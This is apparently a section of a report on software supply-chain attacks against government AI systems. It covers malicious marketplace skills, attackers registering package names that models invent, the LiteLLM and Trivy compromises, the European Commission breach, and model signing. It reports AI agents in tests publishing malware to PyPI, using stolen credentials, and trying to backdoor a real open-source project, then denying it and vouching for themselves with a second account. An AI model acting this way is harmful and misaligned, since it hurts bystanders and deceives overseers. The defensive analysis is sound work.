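The two high figures include accidental vulnerabilities. The first row, about one skill in 630, is the best starting point for estimating deliberate attacks. It is probably an underestimate, because it excludes skills whose behaviour the researchers couldn't confirm, and ClawHavoc alone involved over seven times as many malicious skills.

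A few very active attackers can also change these rates greatly. *Do Not Mention This to the User* attributes 54.1% of the malicious activity it observed to a single actor. Honest publishers also vary widely in how much they publish. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) scanned 6,309 listings on two marketplaces in July and August 2026, excluding the most popular skills and unused skills. The median publisher had one listing in the sample, but the largest had 266, so one publisher's habits could noticeably change a marketplace's score.

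Marketplace scanning misses many malicious skills. Of the 400 that *MalSkills* confirmed, 262 were in three registries that say they run security checks. ClawHub, for example, uses its own moderation system and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. The paper's new scanner was wrong about roughly one in three of the skills it flagged, a far lower error rate than that of the four model-file scanners in Ali and Case's test. Marketplaces removed all 157 skills reported to them in the earlier study.

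### Package names that a model invents

A language model produces package names as it does other text, by predicting what is likely to come next, so it sometimes produces a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist. Normally the installation fails and the agent tries something else. But anyone can register an unused name on PyPI or npm. An attacker can give a popular model many ordinary programming tasks, note which invented names recur, and publish malware under those names. When an agency's AI agent later invents one of them, it installs the attacker's malware.

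Once an attacker has registered a package name that a model invented, checking that the package exists gives no protection. Checking the spelling does not help either, because there is no correct spelling to compare it with. The name postmark-mcp worked in a similar way, although no model invented it, because anyone looking for Postmark's server on npm might well have guessed that name.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers for cybersecurity work, had to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional company's network. The model found setup instructions that told new developers to install a PyPI package that did not exist, and it published a malicious package under that name. The testers had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake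 had left the connection open, so the package went to the real PyPI.

The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and it ran on 15 real systems. The intended victim was fictional, so all 15 belonged to bystanders. One was a security company's scanner, which installed PyPI packages to check them for malware. The malicious code stole credentials from the scanner, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

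The risk to an agency depends on how often its agents invent package names and how often an attacker has already registered those names. Suppose an agent invents a name in one of every 2,000 installations, and a department's agents install 500 packages a day. The department's agents would then request an invented package about once every four days. The actual rate will vary with the model, the programming language and the task. An agency can measure its own rate by logging every package its agents request and counting the names that are missing from the registry. It should also look closely at recently registered names, because an invented name is no longer missing once an attacker has registered it.

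### Claude Mythos 5 and a real open-source project

On 4 August 2026, a few days after Anthropic's disclosure, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported a separate incident. AISI's *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026) describes an exercise on a simulated network in which an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. Nobody had asked the agent to attack anything outside that network.

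Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same basic account. AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data, deliberately gave it internet access, and ran it without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. AISI counts ten of 122 runs because it also tested other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which went beyond the test's scope in one run.

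The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent proposed a change to the project's code on GitHub that combined a working bug fix with hidden malicious code. The agent had wrongly concluded that the project was connected to the exercise. Its plan was for an automatic update to install the altered software on a machine in the simulated network, so that the agent could take control of that machine. If the maintainer had accepted the change, the malicious code could have reached other developers on the project and anyone who later downloaded its installers.

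According to The Hacker News, a bystander read the agent's code and warned publicly that it was malicious. The agent denied this and used a second account to vouch for its work, but the maintainer closed the proposal without merging it. AISI's summary credits the maintainer rather than the bystander. AISI learned of the attempt on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. It stopped all the runs within an hour, by which time the agent had spent 34 hours on the project.

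AISI (2026) repeated in October that the incident caused no real-world harm. The incident is also weak evidence of how often a coding agent would behave this way in an ordinary office, because the safeguards were off and, in some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible without going out of bounds. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they aren't 19 independent events. Still, AISI is part of the British government, so this is a documented case of a public body's own agent attacking someone else's software.

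In July, Anthropic wrote that the model in the PyPI case had mistaken the real internet for part of a simulation. In a more critical account in September, after rerunning parts of the test with altered evidence, it concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards that belief. The model kept attacking even when the signs of a real system were clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack.

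### Approving what an agent may install

The simplest rule is to let agents use only plug-ins and packages on an approved list. If an agent invents a package name, the name won't be on the list and the installation will fail. The list also has to cover plug-ins included in other products, such as the chatbot that came with the General Services Administration's maintenance software.

The list of approved packages should specify each package's publisher, version and hash as well as its name. An agency that had approved only the name postmark-mcp on 16 September 2025 would have received the malicious version under that name the next day. Someone should also confirm with the supposed maker that the package is genuine. According to Vuksan, software that enforces such rules can check whether an agent has permission to install a package, but not whether the package is genuine.

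The agency should also keep a copy of each plug-in's description and, if the text changes, block the plug-in until a person has read the new version. This takes little effort and would catch harmful instructions that a publisher added later. It would not have caught postmark-mcp, whose harmful change was a line of code, so any change to the files should also require new approval. If the publisher runs the plug-in on its own servers, the agency can't see the code and may have only the description to compare, which is a good reason to be stricter about approving remote plug-ins.

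The agent can request a dependency that isn't on the list, and a person can decide whether to allow it. The reviewer should look up the publisher and the package's age, and read the code or have someone else inspect it, without relying on the agent's reasons for requesting it. Anthropic found that one of its monitors, which read models' reasoning, would have missed the PyPI attack because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. A second AI model that reviews a package by reading its documentation could presumably be misled in the same way the first was.

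Human review stopped the malicious change in AISI's case, but AISI warns that in several instances the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. It is hard to stay vigilant if an agent sends fifty requests a day. If agents can freely use packages that staff have already approved, reviewers will see fewer requests and can spend longer on each.

Written instructions to the agent are also worth having. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to phrase limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. But an agency shouldn't rely on instructions to keep out bad software. Haryati and Zychlinski's credential-stealing model did not follow its instructions, and a malicious description can contradict the agency's instructions. The program that installs packages has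 to enforce the list itself, regardless of what the agent has read.

Chu reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no published defence against attacks that come through plug-in marketplaces and either build up over several sessions or wait for a trigger. One person classified all the papers, and the survey doesn't cover every commercial product, so it may have missed some defences. But an agency that buys such a defence has little independent research to check the seller's claims against.

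## How one compromised component spreads between public bodies

The malicious version of Trivy that stole LiteLLM's publishing token also reached the European Commission. Nine days later, criminals published data from a web hosting service that dozens of EU bodies shared. Most of those bodies presumably had no say in whether the Commission used Trivy.

A compromised component can spread between public bodies in at least four ways. The bodies may share a platform that installs it. An attacker may steal credentials from one body and use them to get into another. Bodies may separately install the same dependency, or use models derived from the same original. If an agency searches its own servers for a compromised package and finds nothing, it has ruled out only some of these routes.

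### The European Commission breach

CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, reports that the European Commission unknowingly used a compromised version of Trivy that it had received through normal update channels. Trivy is not an AI component, and CERT-EU mentions none in its account of the breach, but the case shows what the methods used against LiteLLM can do to a government.

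On 19 March 2026, the attackers obtained a key to a Commission account at Amazon Web Services (AWS). The account runs part of the systems behind europa.eu, the EU's public website platform. The same day, they ran TruffleHog, a widely used tool that searches for credentials and can test whether AWS keys work. They also used the stolen key to create a second one, attached it to an existing user to avoid notice, and then explored the account.

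The Commission's security centre received its first alerts on 24 March, about possible misuse of Amazon's interfaces, a possible account takeover and an unusual amount of network traffic. By then, the attackers had been in the account for about five days. By the next day, the centre had secured the stolen key, disabled the new ones and informed CERT-EU. On 28 March, the extortion group ShinyHunters published the stolen data on its leak site. CERT-EU doesn't explain how ShinyHunters got the data.

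The published data was about 91.7 GB compressed, or 340 GB uncompressed. It includes names, usernames and email addresses, mostly from the Commission's own websites. It also includes at least 51,992 files related to outgoing email. Most of these are automated notifications with almost no content, but some are "bounce-back" messages, which may repeat what a member of the public wrote. CERT-EU was still analysing the websites' databases when it published its report.

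The data relates to up to 71 clients of the hosting service: 42 within the Commission and at least 29 other EU bodies. CERT-EU gave these figures before it had finished its analysis. So many bodies were exposed because they used the same hosting service, not because each was broken into separately. The stolen key carried management rights over other Commission accounts, so the attackers could have moved into them, but CERT-EU had found no sign that they did. The attackers didn't alter any websites or take them offline.

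CERT-EU has high confidence that the attackers got in through Trivy, for three reasons: the dates match, the attackers went after cloud credentials, and the Commission was running the compromised version at the time. The third reason is much stronger than the first two, which would also fit other explanations because cloud credential theft is common.

Later evidence also supports CERT-EU's conclusion. Hudson Rock's *From CI Pipeline to Ransomware & Breaches* shows part of a log that the attackers captured from a Commission pipeline. The log contains AWS keys and access tokens for GitLab, a service for storing code and running pipelines. Hudson Rock, a security company that tracks stolen credentials, judges that the tokens and a private key would likely have let the attackers move through the Commission's GitLab systems, but this doesn't show that anyone used them that way.

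The Commission had a separate data leak in 2026, which ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026) reported in November.

### Shared platforms

Any of the 29 other EU bodies could have had its data stolen even if it had banned Trivy and pinned the version of every package it used, because the scanner, the pipeline and the key all belonged to the Commission. The affected bodies also relied on the Commission to tell them what had happened. The Commission sent breach notices to their data protection officers, and on 31 March, three days after the data became public, it began meeting the clients it had identified.

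Several government agencies can depend on one shared AI component. Suppose a central IT department runs a LiteLLM gateway for twenty agencies and stores each agency's keys for its model suppliers there. If the department installs a malicious release, attackers could get all twenty agencies' keys. The benefits agency could search all its own computers and correctly report that it had never installed LiteLLM, even though its keys might have been stolen from the gateway.

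A contractor that runs document assistants for several agencies is also a shared platform, though the agencies may not think of it as one. The supplier of a hosted model is another. The agencies may not know who the other customers are, in which case none of them can tell how far a compromise has spread.

How much an attacker gets from a shared platform depends on how well the platform separates its clients. If each client has its own account and keys, a key stolen from one should give access only to that client's data. But the release pipeline often needs access to every account to update them all, and the malicious Trivy ran in that pipeline.

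### Stolen credentials

An attacker can also use a credential stolen from one public body to get into another's systems. Suppose the benefits agency uses a password to check claims against the tax authority's income records. If malware on the agency's gateway steals that password, the attacker can log in to the tax authority's system, even if the tax authority has never installed an AI component. The tax authority's logs would show a normal login by the benefits agency, except perhaps for the time of day.

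Suppliers can also pass on a compromise. Checkmarx, which makes the KICS security scanner, confirmed that attackers used credentials from the Trivy attack to enter its GitHub repositories and publish malicious software (The Hacker News, 2026). Cisco, which sells network equipment to many governments, lost source code through a development environment that ran the malicious Trivy. Hudson Rock thinks a stolen token likely also gave the attackers access to Cisco's internal packages, but it doesn't report that anyone altered a Cisco product.

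Withdrawing the bad release doesn't stop attackers from using credentials that were already stolen. On 2 July, more than three months after the attack, the FBI warned that people linked to the attackers would probably go on using them. People other than the original thieves may use them too. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes a broker on Telegram offering more than 150 GB of the campaign's data for sale. It also describes a partnership between the attackers and the ransomware group Vect, and cites confirmation by the security company Sophos that at least one Vect attack used the stolen credentials. A foreign intelligence service could presumably buy the same data.

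Replacing the stolen key may not be enough. The attackers in the Commission's account created another key on the first day, so cancelling only the original would have left them with a working key. An agency's staff have to look for every key and user created since the theft.

LiteLLM's second compromise, in October 2026, shows that a leaked key can still work months later. According to GitGuardian (2026), a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, someone accidentally put a file containing an administrative key in a public repository on 27 May. The team deleted the file about three hours later but did not cancel the key. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the key to obtain the GitHub token of an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. With that token and others, the attacker published malicious version 1.107.0 on 21 October. No source has linked this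 attack to the one in March.

The October malware also searched the gateway's database, where LiteLLM stores its users' keys for model suppliers. An agency that shared its gateway with others would have had to tell all of them to replace their keys.

### What the figure of 2,500 organisations means

In August 2026, the security company CloudSEK reported that more than 2,500 companies appeared in data stolen during the March campaign. The report's summary links these companies to LiteLLM, but the data also covers the attacks on Trivy and KICS.

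Most of the exposure seems to have come from Trivy. SOCRadar checked the dates in 2,188 organisations' records and found that 2,085 (95%) showed activity before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared. The earliest record is from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 22 minutes after the attackers redirected Trivy's version tags. LiteLLM can therefore have been the first source of exposure for at most 103 of these organisations, though it may have exposed some of the others again. If the dates are right, GitGuardian is wrong to trace all the attributed records to LiteLLM's "40-minute window".

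Other companies have published their own counts. Hudson Rock obtained a 153 GB archive of stolen files and traced some of them to company domains. In April, *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reported an earlier estimate by the security company Mandiant, which counted environments at online software services.

| Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, cited by Hartman | Online software environments | More than 1,000 |
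| SOCRadar | Organisations with their own record in the data | 2,188 |
| Hudson Rock | Company domains matched to captured files | 2,488 |
| CloudSEK | Companies | More than 2,500 |

The last three figures agree well but probably aren't independent. Hudson Rock's archive holds 433,909 files and CloudSEK gives a total of about 434,000, so both companies are very likely describing the same stolen collection. CloudSEK called the 434,000 "pipelines" in its report, but later told The Hacker News that the figure counts captured files and thefts of data, and that one file is roughly one run of a job. A project that tests its code forty times a day could therefore account for forty files in a day.

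A match in CloudSEK's data shows whose system a file probably came from. CloudSEK rates a match "high confidence" only if the organisation's own domain appears in the captured data, and the name of a code repository supports only a "medium" rating. It uses two separate methods to assign each file to an organisation. If they disagree, it withholds the result, and if they agree, it uses the lower confidence level. CloudSEK would not tell The Hacker News whether it had warned the organisations before naming them, or whether any of them disputed the match.

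If a match is correct, malicious code probably ran in the organisation's pipeline and sent something out. But a match doesn't show that anyone used what was in the file to break in. Some files contained no credentials. For example, CloudSEK lists 2,242 runs for Volkswagen and no secrets. Credentials in other files may have expired, or the organisation may have replaced them in time. A large number of secrets doesn't necessarily mean a bad breach either, since SOCRadar found one record with 3,459 secrets in only six files.

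The details in a captured file can also point to the wrong organisation. In one file GitGuardian describes, the developer's email address pointed to the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the servers belonged to its subsidiary AdsWizz. A warning sent to that address would have gone to the wrong security team. Many other files contain working passwords but nothing that identifies their owner, so nobody can warn the organisations concerned.

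All of these companies sell security products, so they have a reason to prefer large numbers. CloudSEK's report includes a long advertisement for one such product, though CloudSEK also warns repeatedly that exposure is not proof of compromise.

### Which public bodies the March campaign reached

The European Commission is the only public body publicly confirmed as a victim of the March campaign. The other five victims that Hudson Rock profiles are companies. Hudson Rock says it also warned more than 250 organisations privately, and lists "Government & Research" among their sectors without naming any.

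SOCRadar found eight .gov domains in the data but does not name them. Such domains belong mainly to US federal, state and local bodies. Nobody has confirmed that attackers used credentials from any of the eight.

Counting government domains would miss the Commission, which uses europa.eu, and any agency whose systems a contractor runs under the contractor's name. State-owned companies are also easy to overlook. CloudSEK's list of high-confidence matches includes 25 secrets for Deutsche Bahn, the German state's railway company, and 823 for Fortum, an energy company majority-owned by the Finnish state, though neither entry proves a breach.

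The attackers probably took credentials from more than one public body, given the eight domains and the files that nobody can identify. It is not known how many of those bodies were actually broken into.

### Common dependencies

Two agencies can install the same compromised release without sharing a platform or exchanging credentials. SOCRadar lists several AI development frameworks that depend on LiteLLM, including MLflow, DSPy and CrewAI. So the benefits agency and a health ministry might buy different assistants from different contractors and both end up with LiteLLM.

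In that case, whether a release reaches an agency depends largely on timing. Suppose a system takes the newest version of a package every time it is rebuilt, and the rebuilds come at random times, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. If a malicious release is available for $w$ hours, the system makes $\lambda w$ builds in that time on average. The chance that it makes none is $e^{-\lambda w}$, so the chance that it installs the release at least once is

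$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda w}.$$

With one build a day, $\lambda$ is 1/24 per hour. For the 40-minute window that LiteLLM reported, $w$ is 2/3 of an hour, so $\lambda w$ is 1/36 and $P$ is about 2.7%. With PyPI's more reliable figure of 2 hours 32 minutes, $P$ is 10.0%.

Suppose 100 public bodies use the package. Each could build its own system, five platforms could each build systems for 20 bodies, or one platform could serve all 100. The table assumes that every builder rebuilds once a day on average, independently of the others, and that a bad release on a platform exposes all its clients.

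| Time available | Arrangement | Average number of bodies exposed | Chance of any exposure | Chance of 20 or more exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 100 separate systems | 2.7 | 94% | Less than one in a billion |
| 40 minutes | Five platforms | 2.7 | 13% | 13% |
| 40 minutes | One platform | 2.7 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 hours 32 minutes | 100 separate systems | 10 | Over 99.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 hours 32 minutes | Five platforms | 10 | 41% | 41% |
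| 2 hours 32 minutes | One platform | 10 | 10% | 10% |

In this example, sharing platforms doesn't change the average number of exposed bodies, but it concentrates the exposure in fewer attacks. With separate systems, a government should expect almost every 40-minute attack to expose a few bodies, and it has to check all 100 to find them. With five shared platforms, most such attacks would expose no one, but a successful one would expose at least 20 bodies on the same day. Five platforms are quicker to check, but a government may not have enough incident staff to help 20 agencies at once.

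The averages are equal only if agencies and platforms build equally often, which is probably unrealistic because a platform with many clients is likely to release changes more often than a small agency. If each of the five platforms built ten times a day at random times, each would have a 65% chance of installing the bad release during PyPI's window, and the average number of exposed bodies would rise from 10 to 65. A well-run platform could more than offset this added risk by not installing the newest version automatically. An agency or platform that has set its builds to use an earlier, safe version will not install the bad one, however often it builds.

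Real builds don't happen at random times, either. The first malicious LiteLLM version appeared at 11:39 a.m. in Brussels, which was 6:39 a.m. in Washington. If a European agency built once a day, at a random time in an eight-hour working day that included all of PyPI's window, the same formula gives a 27% chance that the build fell within the window. An agency that built only at 2 a.m. would have missed it. If many agencies copy the same nightly schedule, their risks are no longer independent, and a malicious release available at that hour could reach all of them even if they share no platform.

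### Models derived from other models

Models spread between public bodies less visibly. One contractor may fine-tune a public model for a benefits agency, and another may start from the same model for a court or a hospital. The resulting models have different names, weights and purposes, but any harmful behaviour in the original could survive in both.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, measured how widely such models spread. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's scan database listed in January 2026 as having security problems. They searched public GitHub code for each model's exact name and used Hugging Face's records to find models derived from it and web applications that referred to it.

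They found that 3,757 of the models, or 22.1%, appeared in at least one GitHub project. Projects that referred to a listed model had produced 185 software packages, most of them ready-to-run software images. Another 1,239 applications on Hugging Face referred to a listed model. Developers had used 136 of the listed models as the starting point for 419 others, which people had downloaded 22,963 times in total.

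This study uses "vulnerable" unusually broadly, for any model that Protect AI's scans flagged, whether for risky instructions in its file or for a structure that does something suspicious. Nguyen and colleagues did not show that all 16,977 were malicious, and the earlier tests of scanners suggest that many were not. The study's "backdoor" category refers to hidden changes in a model's structure, so it provides little evidence about behaviour trained into the weights, which is the kind most likely to pass from one model to the next.

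A few popular models account for much of the total, but two of them give no good reason for alarm. The object detector YOLO11 has 100 of the 419 derivatives, and the loading tool PickleBall blocked many harmless YOLO models. The model that appears most often in GitHub code is one that Hugging Face made for software tests.

The study's main example is distilbert-student, a small model that classifies text as positive or negative. It has more than 655,000 downloads, and Protect AI's database lists it because loading its file could run code. Nguyen and colleagues found it in 449 GitHub projects and 82 applications, and identified 24 models derived from it. Only four of these models had moved to the safer safetensors format. Most of the others had never been scanned, so nobody knows whether they have the same problem.

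A model fine-tuned from a compromised one may inherit only part of the compromise. When a contractor fine-tunes a model, the training software normally saves the new version to a new file, which leaves behind any malicious instruction in the original pickle file. A malicious loading script or chat template is more likely to survive, because developers often copy it along with the model. A backdoor trained into the weights can also survive, as Hu and colleagues showed for backdoors planted in pretraining.

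Most of the flagged problems seem to have entered with a new upload instead of being inherited from an earlier model. Protect AI had flagged only 43 of the 419 derivatives, though it would probably have flagged more if it had scanned them all. Of the flagged models, 3,765 name a model they were based on, but that earlier model was also flagged in only 57 cases.

Nguyen and colleagues also examined how developers use the flagged models in 1,156 Python files from 817 projects. None of the recurring patterns they found included a check of where the model came from, and some developers had explicitly allowed the model's own code to run. This is discouraging, but models can be checked outside the program that loads them. If an agency inspects models before copying them to an internal registry, its developers' code may still contain no check.

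These numbers count connections along which a harmful model could spread, but they don't measure how often this has happened. None of the confirmed breaches in the March campaign came from altered weights. The risk to governments of a backdoor spreading through derived models is still inferred from how people reuse models. But the Commission's breach shows that shared platforms and stolen credentials have already exposed public bodies.

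A harmful model would also be harder to recall than a harmful package. Once PyPI had quarantined LiteLLM's two bad versions, anyone could search for their version numbers. If Hugging Face removed a bad model, its derivatives would stay online under other accounts, and their hashes would not match any on a list of bad files. The study could find derivatives only because their publishers had filled in a field naming the original model. If the benefits agency's contractor left that field blank, the registry would have no record that the agency's model came from the bad one.

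## What signatures and build records prove

The contractor could fill part of that gap by delivering each model with a signed list of its files and a signed record of how it made them. If the record named the original model, the agency could quickly check whether its copy came from one that a registry had withdrawn. Many software publishers already provide such documents. LiteLLM began signing its ready-made images in spring 2026, but on 21 October its own release pipeline built, signed and published malware.

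### Signing a model, step by step

Suppose the contractor has just finished the small model that sorts the agency's documents. Its folder contains a weights file, a settings file, a vocabulary and a loading script. The contractor takes the first four steps below, and the agency takes the last.

1. A signing program computes a hash of every file in the folder, including the small ones.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, called a manifest.
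3. It signs the manifest with the contractor's private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature, but only the private key can produce it.
4. It enters the signature in a public log, whose design makes it very hard to change or remove an entry without someone noticing.
5. Before loading the model, the agency's server computes the hashes again, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature and the signer's identity.

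In symbols, the manifest $M$ and signature $\sigma$ are

$$M = \big\{(\text{name}_1, H(f_1)), \dots, (\text{name}_n, H(f_n))\big\}, \qquad \sigma = \text{Sign}_k(M),$$

where $f_1, \dots, f_n$ are the files, $H$ is the hash function and $k$ is the private key. The agency should accept the folder only if $\sigma$ is the contractor's valid signature on $M$, every file has the hash listed for it, and no file is missing or extra.

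If an attacker changes even one byte of the weights file on its way to the agency, the file's hash changes too. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and a tiny change gives a completely different result. The hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The altered file's hash therefore doesn't match the expected one, and the server does not load the model.

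The attacker could edit the manifest to contain the new hash, but then the contractor's signature would no longer match the manifest. Signing the edited manifest with another key would produce a valid signature from the wrong person, so the agency has to check whose signature it is as well as whether it is valid. The attacker's remaining option is to get the contractor's own systems to sign the altered model.

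A mismatch between a file and its signature doesn't prove an attack, since a damaged download or an honest conversion can also cause one. For example, if an outsider compresses a popular model and uploads the smaller copy, the original maker's signature doesn't cover that copy.

The agency must finish the check before it loads the model, because any malicious instructions in a pickle file run during loading. It should also load the same copy it checked, because a second download could be different.

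The signature may not cover every file in the folder, either. Release notes for the model-signing library from Sigstore, an open-source signing project, describe an option to leave files out. The library now records the excluded files in the signature and can skip them automatically during verification. Excluding notes and temporary files is convenient, but an agency should read the list of exclusions because an attacker could change an excluded loading script without causing a mismatch.

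The library follows the OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS), which the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, introduced in June 2025. OMS puts the manifest and signature in a separate file, so it works with any model format and doesn't alter the model. A publisher can sign with its own key, a certificate from its organisation, or Sigstore's "keyless" method.

### Signing without a stored key

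If a publisher keeps a private key for years, an attacker who copies it can sign files anywhere. Keyless signing avoids the long storage by using temporary keys. GitLab's *Use Sigstore for keyless signing and verification* explains that Cosign, Sigstore's signing tool, requests a pair of keys for one signing job, records the pair in a public log and then discards it. To get the keys, the pipeline presents a GitLab token that identifies the user who ran the pipeline and certifies that a pipeline made the request.

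The agency then checks the signer's identity instead of a particular key. It has to specify which identity it expects. Sigstore will give a certificate to almost anyone with a suitable online account, so a setting that accepts any valid Sigstore signature would also accept an attacker's.

The public log helps a publisher more than it helps the agency. A publisher can notice an unintended signature made in its name, but only if someone is watching the log. An agency can use the log's evidence without contacting the log each time. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* says that Sigstore's newer tools can verify content offline, which suits government networks with no internet connection.

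The same post lists Homebrew, which distributes software for Apple computers, as adopting Sigstore-signed records in May 2024, followed by PyPI in November 2024 and Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, in January 2025. NVIDIA's NGC catalogue adopted model signing in July 2025. NGC is the only model registry that Sigstore names, although it mentions "several others". A registry that has adopted signing can still contain unsigned items. PyPI, for instance, lets publishers attach signed records to their packages but doesn't require them to.

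### Records of how a component was built

The contractor's signature on the small model doesn't show how the contractor made it. To find that out, the agency needs a provenance record, a signed statement of how and where someone built a component, and from what. Most such records use in-toto, an open format with three main parts: the hash of the file, the type of statement, and the statement itself. For the small model, the statement could list the hashes of the original model and the training examples, the version of the training program, and the machine that ran that program.

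SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines what a build record should contain and how far a user can trust it. At build level 1, a record exists, but the publisher could have written anything in it. Level 2 requires the build to run on a hosted service, which signs the record. Level 3 also requires that one build can't affect another and that a build's instructions can't access the key that signs its record. Version 1.2, from November 2025, added separate levels for how a project controls its source code, the highest of which requires a second person to review every change.

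A contractor that trains models on its own computers will usually have no independent service to sign the record. If the contractor writes "trained on 40,000 tenancy agreements", the agency has only the contractor's own signed statement as evidence. The statement is still useful in a dispute and for tracing a withdrawn model, but it is weaker evidence than a level 3 record for a software package.

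Unlike a matching hash or a valid signature, a trustworthy provenance record establishes which process built a file. But a file that steals an agency's passwords can have all three.

### The LiteLLM release of 21 October

The attack started with the administrative key that LiteLLM's team leaked in May and never cancelled. According to Wang (2026) in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, the key gave access to an experimental platform on which AI agents proposed code changes. The platform needed a GitHub token to do this, and the team had given it one belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation rather than a limited token for a service account. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive changes, but not when they use this kind of token.

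The attacker took the token on 10 October and used it to run pipelines that copied out other credentials, including the tokens of two engineers. The attacker then proposed a change that would make the repository that releases LiteLLM fetch its code from a malicious repository, but couldn't get the required approval. So the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions, made the change, started a release with one stolen identity and approved it with another.

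| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 11:40 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 to PyPI and the image registries |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's team learns of the release |
| By 13:23 | PyPI stops offering it |
| By 14:20 | The team has removed the malicious images |
| By about 16:10 | The attacker is trying out stolen Amazon credentials |

Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the attacker checked which of Amazon's AI models the stolen accounts could use. The security company Wiz said this fitted "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI services on someone else's account and the victim is billed. An agency that read about the attack the next morning and replaced its keys at once could already have been paying for requests it hadn't made.

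Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads. One pipeline can download a package many times, so there may have been far fewer users than the "tens of thousands" Martin describes. However, Wiz's figure seems to cover only the package, not the images. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release when Martin's article appeared on 26 October.

Agencies running LiteLLM's official image escaped the March attack, but in October the labels "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all pointed to malicious images on both Docker Hub and GitHub's registry, according to *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026). Even a server set to use the cautious-sounding "main-stable" could have fetched the malware when it restarted. Customers running LiteLLM's private enterprise release were unaffected.

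An agency that checked version 1.107.0 before installing it would probably have obtained these results:

| Check | What a pass establishes | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the hash with the registry's | The download is the file that the registry offers | Pass |
| Verify the image's signature with LiteLLM's public key | LiteLLM's key signed the image | Pass |
| Check that a provenance record names LiteLLM's release pipeline | That pipeline built the release | Pass |
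| Check that a provenance record names LiteLLM's public code as the source | The release came from the code that users can inspect | Fail, if the record lists what the pipeline really fetched |
| Rebuild the release from LiteLLM's public code and compare | The release contains what that code produces | Fail |

The provenance rows are partly hypothetical, since in the spring LiteLLM had listed SLSA records only as a planned next step. Even SLSA level 3 would not have stopped the release, because it protects a build from interference and nobody interfered with this one. The pipeline carried out the instructions it had, so the build record would have been accurate even though the release was malicious.

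The fourth check is less reliable than it looks. A build record always names the repository whose instructions the build service ran, which here was LiteLLM's genuine release repository, but it may omit code that those instructions downloaded. To catch this kind of redirection, an agency needs a record that also lists the downloaded code, and a rule that rejects any release with code from an unexpected source.

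### Why the March hardening failed

LiteLLM had rebuilt its pipeline only seven months earlier. On 30 October it published *What we are changing after October 21*, a post about why the security changes it made after March had not prevented the second attack. Wang's account of the attack chain shows how the attacker got past each of the main changes.

After March, LiteLLM moved releases into a separate repository so that a compromised test could no longer easily reach the release credentials. The attacker's first attempt on that repository failed because nobody approved the change. A later attempt succeeded because the attacker had an owner's token, and an owner could switch off the repository's protections.

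LiteLLM had also stopped storing a PyPI token, the credential stolen in March. It adopted Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI accepts uploads from a named pipeline after verifying its identity each time. But an attacker who controls what the pipeline builds doesn't need to steal a token. Fixed version labels for images, which would have prevented an attack like the redirected Trivy tags, didn't help either, because the attacker published a new version instead of changing an old one.

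LiteLLM signed its images with a single stored key. Its instructions recommended fetching the public key from one fixed point in the project's history, as the strongest way to be sure of having the original. This guards against a substituted key, but it did not help in October, because the pipeline signed with the genuine key.

Normally an authorised engineer started each LiteLLM release, and a special account locked to a physical device in the company's office approved it. Earlier that week the team had relaxed this rule to release bug fixes faster, so that any two engineers could start and approve a release between them. The attacker had two engineers' tokens, which was enough to satisfy the relaxed rule. Wang points out that someone with the owner's token could have removed the stricter rule anyway, and this is right as long as the rule is a GitHub setting. If agencies themselves had required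 a second signature from a device that no GitHub account controls, the attacker would have had to get hold of the device or persuade whoever held it to sign.

### What keyless signing changed

LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and stopped using a stored key on 15 November, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3. It probably made these changes because the attacker had run pipelines designed to copy every secret within reach, and the team was treating all its keys as stolen. If the attacker had copied the signing key, they could have kept producing valid signatures on their own computer long after LiteLLM repaired its pipeline.

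Replacing the key doesn't automatically protect an agency that followed the earlier advice to pin the original public key in its settings. Its servers will keep trusting the old key until someone changes the settings. The agency can still run older releases, but it should identify them by their hashes.

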